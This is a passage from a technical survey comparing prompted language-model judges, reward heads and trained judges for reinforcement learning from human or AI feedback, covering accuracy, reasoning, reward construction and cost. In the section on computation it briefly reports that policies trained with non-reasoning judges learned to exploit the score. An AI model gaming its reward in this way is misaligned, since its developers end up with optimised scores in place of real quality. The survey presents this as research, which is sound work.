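Lee and colleagues measured how often the largest PaLM 2 agreed with human labels under different prompts, using 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. The basic instructions are little more than a request to choose the better answer. The detailed instructions resemble a guide for human labellers and, for summaries, define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

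| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Basic, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning and two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

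Adding written reasoning raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points with the basic prompt, and by less with the detailed one. Worked examples helped only on harmlessness. On summaries, eight examples with detailed instructions cut agreement to 69.8%. The team checked whether poorly chosen examples were to blame by trying ten different single examples with the basic prompt, and none did better than no example. The team suggests that the model already understood the task and that the examples distracted it. At these sample sizes, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

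Murugadoss and colleagues tested instructions more broadly, using 34 criteria from eight datasets. One prompt asked only about quality, another named a criterion such as coherence, and a third added a full rubric with a definition and a description of each score. They put the average gain from fuller rubrics, across models and criteria, at no more than about 4%. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.41 with the generic prompt to 0.47 with the named criterion, and stayed at 0.47 with the full rubric. The rubric helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 more. Its correlation rose from 0.26 with the generic prompt to 0.29 with the named criterion and 0.35 with the full rubric.

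Answers can also be scored by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model and requires no rating question. For the small Mistral model, perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.32, slightly better than the model's own ratings did under any prompt tested. A weak judge's ratings may therefore depend partly on how familiar the text is and only partly on the criterion in the prompt.

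### What written reasoning does to the probabilities

Lee and colleagues first ask the judge to explain which summary is better. They then add the explanation to the original prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before.

Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on what the judge has to produce. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning usually made judges less accurate when they gave scores. With the weighted average, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. When judges had to name the better answer, the smaller models relied on reasoning. Without it, Prometheus 2's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, a set of human-labelled chatbot answers. Results for GPT-4o were mixed. Lee and colleagues also had their judge name a winner, which may be why they saw gains from reasoning.

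Reasoning can hurt scores because it hides the judge's uncertainty. If *z* is a piece of written reasoning, the judge's overall probability of preferring B is

$$P(B) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(B \mid z)$$

A judge with a 60% chance of choosing B might write an argument for B in six runs out of ten and for A in the other four. Once it has written either argument, its verdict is nearly certain, so a single run gives a probability close to 0 or 1 and hides the original 60–40 split. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this narrowing on RewardBench, where the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution, on a 0-to-1 scale, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

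In principle, sampling many arguments and averaging the resulting verdicts would restore the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues tried this with 16 samples, and agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at the least random setting and 72.8% at the most random. Four samples gave almost the same results as 16, which suggests that the drop came from worse arguments rather than too few of them. In one of their examples, two summaries describe adopted kittens with a parasite, and only the first names the disease. In a randomly sampled explanation, the model chose the second summary and wrongly said that it named the disease.

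### Turning reasoned verdicts into rewards

Near-certain probabilities are good enough for labelling which of two answers is better, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the reward. Lambert explains that the algorithm scales its adjustment for each answer by a number called the advantage. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

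Suppose a judge that reasons before scoring gives four summaries rewards of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. The advantages are 0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the last, so they don't reflect any difference in quality among the first three. If the last summary had scored 0.98 instead, the four would be nearly tied, but dividing by the small standard deviation would produce the same advantages.

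Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that only 11.7% of one judge's verdict probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9 after reasoning. Their judges were fine-tuned on about 40,000 human comparisons with written explanations, so the results don't directly cover prompted judges. A similar problem is likely in prompted judges, though, given the narrowing that Wang, Zhang and Choi measured in GPT-4o. The fine-tuned judges picked the better answer more often than reward heads trained on the same preferences, but most of that advantage disappeared when the judges' probabilities were used as rewards.

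Their method, ranking-based reward construction, uses only the judge's verdicts, not its probabilities. In one version, the judge compares every pair among the *m* answers to a prompt, and an answer's reward is its number of wins times a constant (0.1 in the main experiments). The verdicts sometimes form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When the judge compares each pair several times, an extra step resolves these cycles by looking for the ranking that agrees with the most verdicts.

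In the other version, the judge compares each answer with *n* fixed reference answers, called anchors, and the reward depends on how many anchors the answer beats. The anchors come from a model that doesn't change during training. If they came from the current policy, they would improve along with it, and an equally good answer would earn less later in training.

Comparing every pair of *m* answers takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 comparisons, while comparing each answer with *n* anchors takes *m* × *n*. With eight answers and eight anchors, as in the main experiments, all pairs take 28 comparisons and anchors take 64, so anchors save comparisons only when the groups are larger or the anchors fewer. Training with anchors was still faster, which the team attributes to preparing the anchors in advance. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy with reward models of the same size. The AlpacaEval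 2 benchmark uses a language model to compare the policy's answers with GPT-4's.

| Source of the reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward head | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Judge's probability | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins over the other answers | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins over the other answers, eight votes per pair | 40.0% | 15.2 hours |
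| Wins over anchors, eight votes per pair | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

The extra judge calls don't explain the gain. In a test with 3-billion-parameter judges and equal numbers of calls, averaging the judge's probabilities over several runs gave a win rate of 30.1%, while using wins over the other answers gave 36.4% and using wins over anchors gave 35.8%. But another language model scored all these results, so they don't establish that people would prefer the new policies.

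If a judge compares all pairs of four answers and its verdicts are consistent, the answers always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. GRPO then assigns advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if the answers are almost equally good. For all-pairs comparison, this casts doubt on Wang, Zhu and colleagues' argument that win counts also reflect how far apart the answers are in quality. Anchors partly avoid the problem, because two similar answers can beat the same number of anchors and earn the same reward.

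## What does each approach cost?

The cost of a reward source comes from the labels needed to build it, the computation for each score, and upkeep as the policy or the standard changes. With a reward head, most of the money is usually spent on labels before reinforcement learning starts. A prompted judge needs no labels to start, but a language model has to process every answer the policy samples and often generate reasoning about it.

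### The price of one comparison

In September 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling one pair of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Their prompt averaged 830 tokens and the judge's explanation 61, and they counted two calls per pair, one for each order of the summaries. In cents, that gives

$$2 \times (830 \times 0.003 + 61 \times 0.006) \approx 5.7$$

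or about $0.06. For people, they used the price of Google Cloud's labelling service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, which comes to $0.67, nearly 12 times as much.

The team notes that this estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the judge. It also seems to undercount the judge's calls. Their method uses one call to write the explanation and another to read the verdict, so each pair takes four calls. Billing the extra two in full would raise the judge's cost to about $0.11 and cut the ratio from 12 to 6.

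The table repeats the original two-call calculation with list prices from September to November 2026. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and an earlier OpenAI price list, and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*. The last column assumes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, because newer models often produce much longer reasoning. Models split text into tokens differently, so the figures are approximate.

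| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per pair, 61 tokens of reasoning | Cost per pair, 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 1.8 cents | 9.3 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 0.9 cents | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.45 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | 0.23 cents | 1.2 cents |
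| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.02 cents | 0.12 cents |

Lambert estimates that a human preference in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. At $1, it costs about 55 times as much as a comparison by the most expensive judges if their explanations are brief, but only about 11 times as much if they generate 1,000 tokens. The latter is close to the 2023 ratio. Prices per token have fallen since then, but a comparison with long reasoning by one of today's strongest models costs more than a short one by GPT-4 did.

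Lambert gives no separate rate for experts. If a doctor or lawyer is paid $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes to compare two long answers, each label would cost $25 before any vendor's fee. A judge model would save the most money in these fields, but its labels there also need the most checking. Lee and colleagues advise treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

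### Costs around the labels

The price per label understates what a team spends on human data. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and vendor first have to agree on detailed instructions, including how to handle corner cases. The early batches are partly for calibration, and the team can expect to discard more of them than of later ones. If a team pays $1 per label and discards a third of the labels, each usable label costs $1.50. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never reaches a final model.

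Buyers also have to book maths and coding labellers weeks ahead, and they can't easily postpone the work if their model isn't ready. A team without working training and evaluation software may receive its last batches of labels before it has learned anything from the first.

A prompted judge also has set-up costs, because someone needs to check that it agrees with people. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs from public datasets for each task. A team with a new task might have to buy its own, which would cost $3,000 to $4,000 at $1 per label.

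### Computation for each score

A reward head needs one forward pass per answer, in which the model reads the prompt and answer once. A judge that gives a one-token verdict also needs only one forward pass, over a slightly longer text. If the two models are the same size, they take about the same amount of compute to run.

Judges usually cost more than reward heads because developers choose larger models, ask for written reasoning or make several calls per answer. Written reasoning is especially expensive because models generate output tokens one at a time but can process many input tokens in parallel. Every judge in the table costs five times as much per output token as per input token.

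Running a reasoning judge during training can take as much hardware as training the policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. They used another four such servers to run the judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters. A full run of 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours, or 3,840 GPU-hours for the policy and the same for the judge. The judge may have needed less, because some of its GPUs may have been idle while the policy was generating text or being updated.

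These judges were fine-tuned, but a prompted judge of the same size would take as much computation to run if it wrote as much. Fine-tuning took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, based on the times the team reports for each stage. Running the judge for one policy therefore took at least two and a half times as much computation as training the judge. Judges that didn't reason would have needed much less hardware, but the policies trained with them quickly learned to exploit the score.

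In experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, training with a reasoning judge's probabilities took only 28% longer than training with a reward head of the same size.

Liu and colleagues mostly had their judges rate answers one at a time, because comparing answers in pairs takes far more computation. With eight answers to a prompt, rating takes eight calls to the judge, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56.

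### A break-even example

Suppose a team is choosing between a reward head trained on human labels and a prompted judge, under these assumptions:

- The head needs 50,000 human comparisons at $1 each, or $50,000 in total.
- Each training run uses 50,000 prompts, and the policy writes eight answers to each.
- The judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, in both orders.
- Each call reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500.

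One run then takes 50,000 × 8 × 2 = 800,000 judge calls, which use 800 million input tokens and 400 million output tokens. At $2 and $10 per million, the input costs $1,600 and the output costs $4,000, for a total of $5,600 per run.

The head also has to read all 400,000 answers. With 8 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens per prompt and answer, this should take about 14 hours on one A100, assuming the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $28 per run. If *L* is the cost of the labels, *J* the judge's cost per run and *H* the head's, the two approaches cost the same after

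$$n = \frac{L}{J-H}$$

runs.

| Judge's price (input / output) | Judge's cost per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $8 / $40 | $22,400 | about 2 |
| $2 / $10 | $5,600 | about 9 |
| $0.10 / $0.50 | $280 | about 200 |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the $2/$10 judge gave its verdict without reasoning, a run would cost about $1,600 and the break-even point would move from 9 runs to 32. If human labels cost $10 each, the break-even point would move to about 90 runs.

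Nine runs is not many for a team developing a new training method. Lambert estimates that working out a recipe can take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs. Most experiments are smaller than a full run, but their judge calls add up, whereas the team can reuse one reward head for all of them.

Discounts are of limited help in training. Anthropic halves its prices for batch requests, which it processes asynchronously, and OpenAI takes 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours. But a training loop needs its scores before it can take the next step, so 1,200 steps with a two-hour wait each could take 100 days. Caching, which charges less for text the model has recently read, is more practical. A 2,000-token rubric repeated in all 800,000 calls would add $3,200 to a run with GPT-6.2 Sol at the full input price, but about $160 at the cached price. Caching doesn't reduce the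 cost of output tokens, which is most of the bill in this example.

A team can also run an open model on hardware it owns or rents. At $2 per GPU-hour, the judge servers that Liu and colleagues used would cost about $7,700 for a full run. That is in the same range as the cost of the mid-priced judge above, though the workloads were different.

### Paying the judge once

Canonical RLAIF avoids most of these calls by training a reward head on the judge's labels. Labelling 50,000 pairs in both orders takes 100,000 calls, which cost $700 with the $2/$10 judge, or $350 at Anthropic's batch rates. Labelling can use the batch discount because the training loop doesn't have to wait for it. After that, each run costs about $28 for the head, compared with $5,600 for calling the judge directly.

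It is also more practical to use a larger judge when it only has to label a dataset once. Lee and colleagues make this point about canonical RLAIF, for which they labeled pairs with the largest PaLM 2. For direct RLAIF, they used the smallest version to save computation, although it agreed with people less often.

The reward head becomes less accurate as the policy changes, so the team has to retrain it on labels for new answers. How often it needs retraining depends on how far the policy has moved, which the KL penalty partly controls.

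Refreshing a head trained on a judge's labels mainly takes time, not money. Labelling 10,000 new pairs with the same judge would cost $140. Human labels would cost $10,000 and could take weeks, during which the policy may change again. Lambert says that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, and cites Llama 2, whose developers collected preferences in 14 stages.

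Staleness can keep the head from ever becoming cheaper than the judge. The mid-priced judge costs $5,600 per run, which would buy 5,600 human labels at $1 each, so the head never breaks even if every run needs more fresh labels than that.

A rented judge doesn't go stale in this way, but the company that provides it can withdraw it. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users and will keep existing fine-tuned models running only until it retires the models they are built on. A replacement judge may score the same answers differently, so the team would need to check its agreement with people again, and scores from before and after the switch may not be comparable. A team avoids this problem if it runs its own copy of an open model or keeps its own reward head.

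### Buying fewer labels

Some preference pairs need no paid labeller. As Lambert describes, many chat products occasionally show users two replies and record which they choose, although companies don't always use these choices for training. Developers can also construct pairs, for example by asking a model for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g" and then for the same poem without that condition. The first poem is the better answer to the first request, so nobody has to compare them. This method works only for requirements that a developer can add or remove, so it wouldn't help much with judging which summary of the beach post is more faithful.

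Another option is to have a judge label most pairs and send only the hard ones to people.

Active selection tries to get more from each paid label by choosing the pairs that should teach the model most. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared one such method with random selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, using the same number of labels for each. They used online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs drawn from its own answers during training, without a separate reward model. The selection method first picked the prompts where the policy was least certain what to write, then chose the pairs of answers to those prompts where the policy's own probabilities implied the strongest preference.

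The team trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with labels from several reward models and versions of GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over the starting model, and it made each cycle of selecting, labelling and training take about 20 times as long. The team argues that the policy's own answers are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

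Active selection did help in one case, when Gemma 2B was trained on harmlessness. Training on random pairs lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one reward model and 12.4 with another, while active selection hardly changed it. The results for random selection varied widely because some runs collapsed. Active selection seems to have prevented the collapses, but it didn't raise win rates much.

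The extra time active selection takes matters less with human labels than with AI labels. If it halved the number of $10 labels a team needed, even a twentyfold slowdown might be acceptable. The lack of improvement in win rate is therefore stronger evidence against the method than the slowdown is.

This evidence is limited for someone training a reward head, though, because all the labels came from models and the team trained policies directly instead of training a head. They also tested only one way of selecting pairs, which was to choose those with strong implied preferences. This may not have been the best way, because DPO uses a logistic loss like the one for reward heads, so a label that confirms an already strong preference changes the weights very little. Such pairs help mainly when the policy is wrong about them.

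### Relabelling when the standard changes

Suppose the team in the break-even example decides that summaries must always include the writer's question. The 50,000 human labels record which summaries people preferred under the old instructions, and don't show which they would prefer under the new ones. Replacing all of them would cost another $50,000, plus the time to write new instructions and collect the labels. Retraining the head would cost much less than that.

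If the head was trained on a judge's labels, the team can edit the judge's prompt and relabel the same 50,000 pairs for $700. The old pairs are useful only if some contain one summary that includes the question and one that doesn't. Otherwise the team also has to sample new summaries.

A judge used directly needs only the new prompt. But the human labels the team used to check the old prompt are also out of date, so checking the new one properly could cost another $3,000 to $4,000.

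## Which approach agrees better with human preferences?

A reward head trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons usually predicts further choices by the same labellers better than a prompted judge does. On pairs from other sources, its advantage is smaller, and sometimes the judge is more accurate. Researchers measure this agreement with pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs on which a scorer picks the response the labeller preferred.

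### New choices by the same labellers

Lee and colleagues report accuracy for heads trained on human labels, heads trained on a judge's labels, and the judges themselves. Every head is built on PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model they used.

| Scorer | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Head trained on the largest judge's labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
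| Largest PaLM 2 as judge, best prompt | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| PaLM 2 XS as judge | 62.7% | – | – |

The judges had an easier test on summaries because the team scored them only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, and it describes no such filter for the pairs used to test the heads. The comparison is fairer on helpfulness and harmlessness, which had no filter. The head trained on human labels leads the largest judge by 7 points on helpfulness and ties with it on harmlessness. The judge's figures also come from the best of several prompts tried on the same pairs, which probably raises them a little.

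At equal model size the gap is much wider. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs when prompted as a judge and on 79.3% with a trained reward head, even though the judge was tested on easier pairs. None of the prompts tried on the largest model changed agreement by nearly that much.

Heads trained on the judge's labels do worse than heads trained on human labels, as expected when people supply the test labels. But a head can be more accurate than the judge it learned from, because random errors in the labels partly cancel out over a large dataset. When PaLM 2 XS labeled summaries, the head trained on its labels reached 66.4% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for the judge.

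A judge's accuracy is also an imperfect guide to the accuracy of a reward head trained on its labels. The judge agreed with people slightly less often under the most basic prompt than under the best one, but labels from the basic prompt produced the more accurate head, at 77.9% compared with 74.2%.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, compared the approaches on one model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using only human labels. They had about 120,000 pairs for text creation, such as poems and headlines, and 50,000 each for maths and code. One annotator labelled each pair and another checked the label.

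| Scorer | Text creation | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, prompted | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6% | 74.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2-7B with a reward head | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2-7B as a trained judge | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

The reward head beats GPT-4o by 14 points on text creation but by only about 1 on code. People can reasonably want different things from a poem or a headline, and the labels record what these annotators wanted, which GPT-4o's general prompt didn't specify. The 10-point gap in maths is harder to explain, because GPT-4o was surely better at maths than a 7-billion-parameter model. The head may have learned features that tend to accompany the preferred answers in this dataset.

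A year earlier, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported a similar pattern in *Llama 2*, where reward models trained on Meta's own comparisons predicted held-out comparisons from that collection better than GPT-4 did. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers comparisons between websites, also concludes that a head trained on enough data from the task can be more accurate than an off-the-shelf judge, but it recommends the judge to teams that lack the data or compute to train a head.

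All these tests favour the head in one respect, because it gets credit on the held-out pairs for any shared habits it has learned from its labellers, such as a preference for copied sentences. Ziegler and colleagues similarly called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same people who supplied its training labels. High accuracy on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the head has learned what the developers wanted.

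### The trained judge

The last row of that table shows a third approach, a judge fine-tuned on the same preference data as the head. Preference data record which answer won but not why, so the reasoning used in training has to come from another source. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had the model write it. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason about a pair of answers and name a winner, then checked its verdict against the preference label.

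One version of their method fine-tuned the model only on reasoning that had led to the right verdict. Another also used the failures. It matched reasoning that ended in the right verdict, *z*<sub>right</sub>, with reasoning about the same pair that ended in the wrong one, *z*<sub>wrong</sub>, and applied the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(z_{\text{right}})}{\pi_0(z_{\text{right}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z_{\text{wrong}})}{\pi_0(z_{\text{wrong}})}\right)$$

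Here π is the judge being trained, π₀ is the judge before training, and β sets how strongly a change in their ratio affects the loss. The formula has the same shape as the loss for a reward head, but it replaces the score with how much more likely the judge has become to write a given piece of reasoning.

On UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs about following general instructions, the judge improved only when its training included failures as well as successes. The version trained on both scored 73.9%, while the version trained only on successes scored 67.4%, no better than the untrained judge's 67.8%. Ye and colleagues found the same with human labels. Without the DPO loss, their trained judge scored 54.6% on text creation, barely above the untrained model's 53.6%. Good and bad judgments share most of their wording, so a model that only imitates good ones can pick up the style without learning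 to tell the answers apart.

The source of the reasoning also mattered. When Mahan and colleagues trained the judge entirely on GPT-4's reasoning, it scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback, lower than before training. They suspect that reasoning unlike the model's own makes poor training data.

### Unfamiliar pairs

Mahan and colleagues built all their scorers on the same 8-billion-parameter model, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the results. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the Bradley–Terry head and the trained judges reached 73–74% accuracy. The prompted judge reached 67.8%, but only when it could reason before answering and the majority vote over 32 attempts was used. When it had to answer at once, it scored 52.3%, close to guessing.

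They then tested the same scorers on RewardBench, which none of them had trained on. The judge trained with DPO scored 81.9%. A simpler trained judge, which gave a verdict without reasoning, scored 78.9%, also higher than the reward head. The paper gives two figures for the prompted judge, 75.2% and 77.8%. Depending on which is used, most or all of the earlier gap between the prompted judge and the reward head had disappeared.

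The reversal was sharper for scorers trained on UltraInteract, a narrower dataset of reasoning problems in maths, code and logic. The table compares these scorers with the prompted judge.

| Scorer | Held-out UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 68.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Bradley–Terry head | about 94% | below 50% | below 78% |
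| Judge trained with DPO | 90.2% | 87.2% | 75.0% |

The reward head was the most accurate scorer on UltraInteract, the kind of data it was trained on, but did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning problems. To fall below chance, it must have relied on some feature that accompanied good answers in UltraInteract and bad ones in RewardBench. Length or layout could be that feature, but Mahan and colleagues don't identify it. The trained judge scored about 4 points lower than the head on UltraInteract but kept nearly all its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning problems.

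The experiment shows how well each scorer learns a standard from examples and applies it to other data. It doesn't directly measure agreement with people, because a language model supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, while UltraInteract pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Think-J* with human training labels, and their reward heads did better. They trained on about 9,800 pairs, mostly from HelpSteer2-Preference, and tested on RewardBench.

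| Scorer | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no reasoning | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| Reward head | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Judge trained by reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 85.3% |

On Llama, the head scored 15 points higher than the prompted judge and nearly matched the trained judge, but on Qwen it did not improve on the prompted judge. Most of the difference between the two heads came from the reasoning category, where the Llama head scored 91.8% and the Qwen head 61.4%. A head can therefore transfer well to new pairs, but it is hard to predict from the training data alone whether it will.

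The trained judge did well on both models. Still, Mahan, Ye and Huang each presented a new way to train judges, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline. Huang and colleagues, for instance, report the better of two training methods for their judge.

### Votes from the public

A fairer comparison of a reward head and a prompted judge would use labels from people whose preferences neither has specialised in. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes close, using 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered answers by 20 models in more than 121 languages. The accuracy figures exclude ties. The last column shows how closely each scorer's ranking of the 20 models matches the ranking from the human votes, where 1 means an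 identical order.

| Scorer | Accuracy on votes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Athene-RM-70B, reward head | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 66.5% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B, reward head | 64.6% | 0.91 |

The best judge and the best reward head are only about one percentage point apart in accuracy. A different prompt could lower a judge's accuracy by more than that. GPT-4o mini dropped from 66.5% to 62.8% with another standard set of judging instructions. Combining several judges raised accuracy only to 68.6%.

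Frick and colleagues also tested both kinds of scorer on pairs of answers from the same model, one correct and one incorrect. This is closer to a reward model's task in training, which is to rank several attempts by one policy. Averaged over five subjects, the reward head Athene-RM-70B picked the correct answer 69% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68%. Claude did better on competition maths (86% to 79%), while Athene-RM-70B did better on code (68% to 54%).

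### Benchmarks built around correct answers

Most recent leaderboards rely less on preferences. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardBench 2* that preferences are too subjective for this purpose, and they mostly use answers that can be checked as right or wrong. In five of the six categories, a scorer has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth, Ties, contains questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Scorers do well there if they rank every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

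These are some of the scores from June 2025:

| Scorer | Type | Average | Precise instructions | Maths | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 77.2 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 86.7 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward head | 76.7 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward head | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 72.3 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 73.4 |

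The best judges and the best reward heads have nearly equal average scores, but their scores differ by category. "Precise instructions" covers requests that a program can check, such as answering without the letter *u*. The best judges did much better there than the heads, perhaps because a judge can reread the instruction and test the answer against it. The heads did better in "Focus", where the bad answers drift away from the question.

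For the factuality category, two language models labelled answers for accuracy, and the team kept only cases where the labels matched. This may favour prompted judges, which could share those models' mistakes. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 had the highest factuality scores among the leading scorers, at 82.7 and 82.9, although one 70-billion-parameter reward head scored 81.3.

The result of a later comparison depends even more on the choice of benchmark. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to list the differences between two answers, decide which of them matter, turn those into a rubric and then give a verdict. The judge averaged 81.1% across RewardBench and RM-Bench, ahead of GPT-4o at 79.6% and ArmoRM, the best reward head they listed, at 79.1%. But ArmoRM scored higher on RewardBench alone, with 90.4% to the judge's 86.1%. The judge's advantage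 came from RM-Bench, which penalises scorers for being swayed by style. It scored 76.1% there, compared with 67.7% for ArmoRM.

ArmoRM and GPT-4o both date from 2024. The prompted models in all these comparisons are well behind current ones, and most of the listed reward heads are old too, so the scores are a poor guide to which approach leads today.

### Does a larger model help judges more?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (January 2026) concluded in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that reward heads are more accurate than judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improve less as model size increases. They averaged accuracy over seven test sets, which include human preferences from HelpSteer3.

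| Scorer | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (R1-Distill-Qwen) | 52.1% at 7B | 66.7% at 32B |
| Trained judge (RM-R1) | 57.6% at 7B | 70.4% at 32B |
| Trained judge (the team's own) | 64.8% at 7B | 73.0% at 32B |
| Best reward head of each size | 68.7% at 8B | 71.8% at 70B |

GPT-5, which was only prompted, had the highest average at 74.6%. Judges gained 8 to 15 points when made about four times as large, while heads gained 3 points when made about nine times as large. The comparison isn't controlled, because the heads came from different developers and differed from the judges in base model and training data.

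More closely matched results show the same pattern. Malik and colleagues trained reward heads on Llama 3.1 Instruct, and their best models scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2 at 8 billion parameters and 76.1 at 70 billion. Ye and colleagues prompted the same two Llama models as judges. Averaging their results over the four categories of the original RewardBench gives 65.7% for the smaller model and 84.1% for the larger. The judges gained much less from size on preference datasets, with increases of 5 points on Infinity-Preference and about 1 point on PKU-SafeRLHF. Size seems to help a judge more with identifying correct answers than with predicting what people like.

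Reward heads can keep improving with size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports heads trained on 26 million curated pairs. Their average accuracy on the RMB benchmark rose from 68.8% with 0.6 billion parameters to 74.9% with 4 billion and 76.2% with 8 billion. An earlier Skywork head with 27 billion parameters scored only 61.5%, less than the new 0.6-billion-parameter head, so better data made more difference than having over forty times as many parameters.

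The trained judge by Wang, Wang and colleagues scored higher partly because its training used HelpSteer3's written critiques, in which people explain why they preferred an answer. The judge received a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the main points of its critique also matched the human critique. Because few datasets contain critiques, the team trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs without them, and kept updating it as the judge changed. Removing the bonus lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's average from 64.8% to 61.6%.

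### How many labels a head needs to overtake a judge

Which approach agrees better with human preferences depends mostly on how good the judge already is. In the Think-J experiments, a reward head trained on 9,800 pairs easily beat Llama 3 8B as a judge but only matched Qwen2.5 7B. In Ye and colleagues' data, a head trained on 50,000 code labels beat GPT-4o by about one point, while one trained on the same number of maths labels beat it by ten. Each of these results covers only one training-set size, though, and none of the studies plots a head's accuracy against the number of labels with a prompted judge on the same chart.

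A rough estimate is possible for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues' head had more than 40,000 training labels and led the largest judge by 6.9 points. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data added about 1.1 points on summaries. If that rate applied here, the lead would be worth about 6.3 doublings, and the head would draw level at

$$\frac{40{,}000}{2^{6.3}} \approx 500$$

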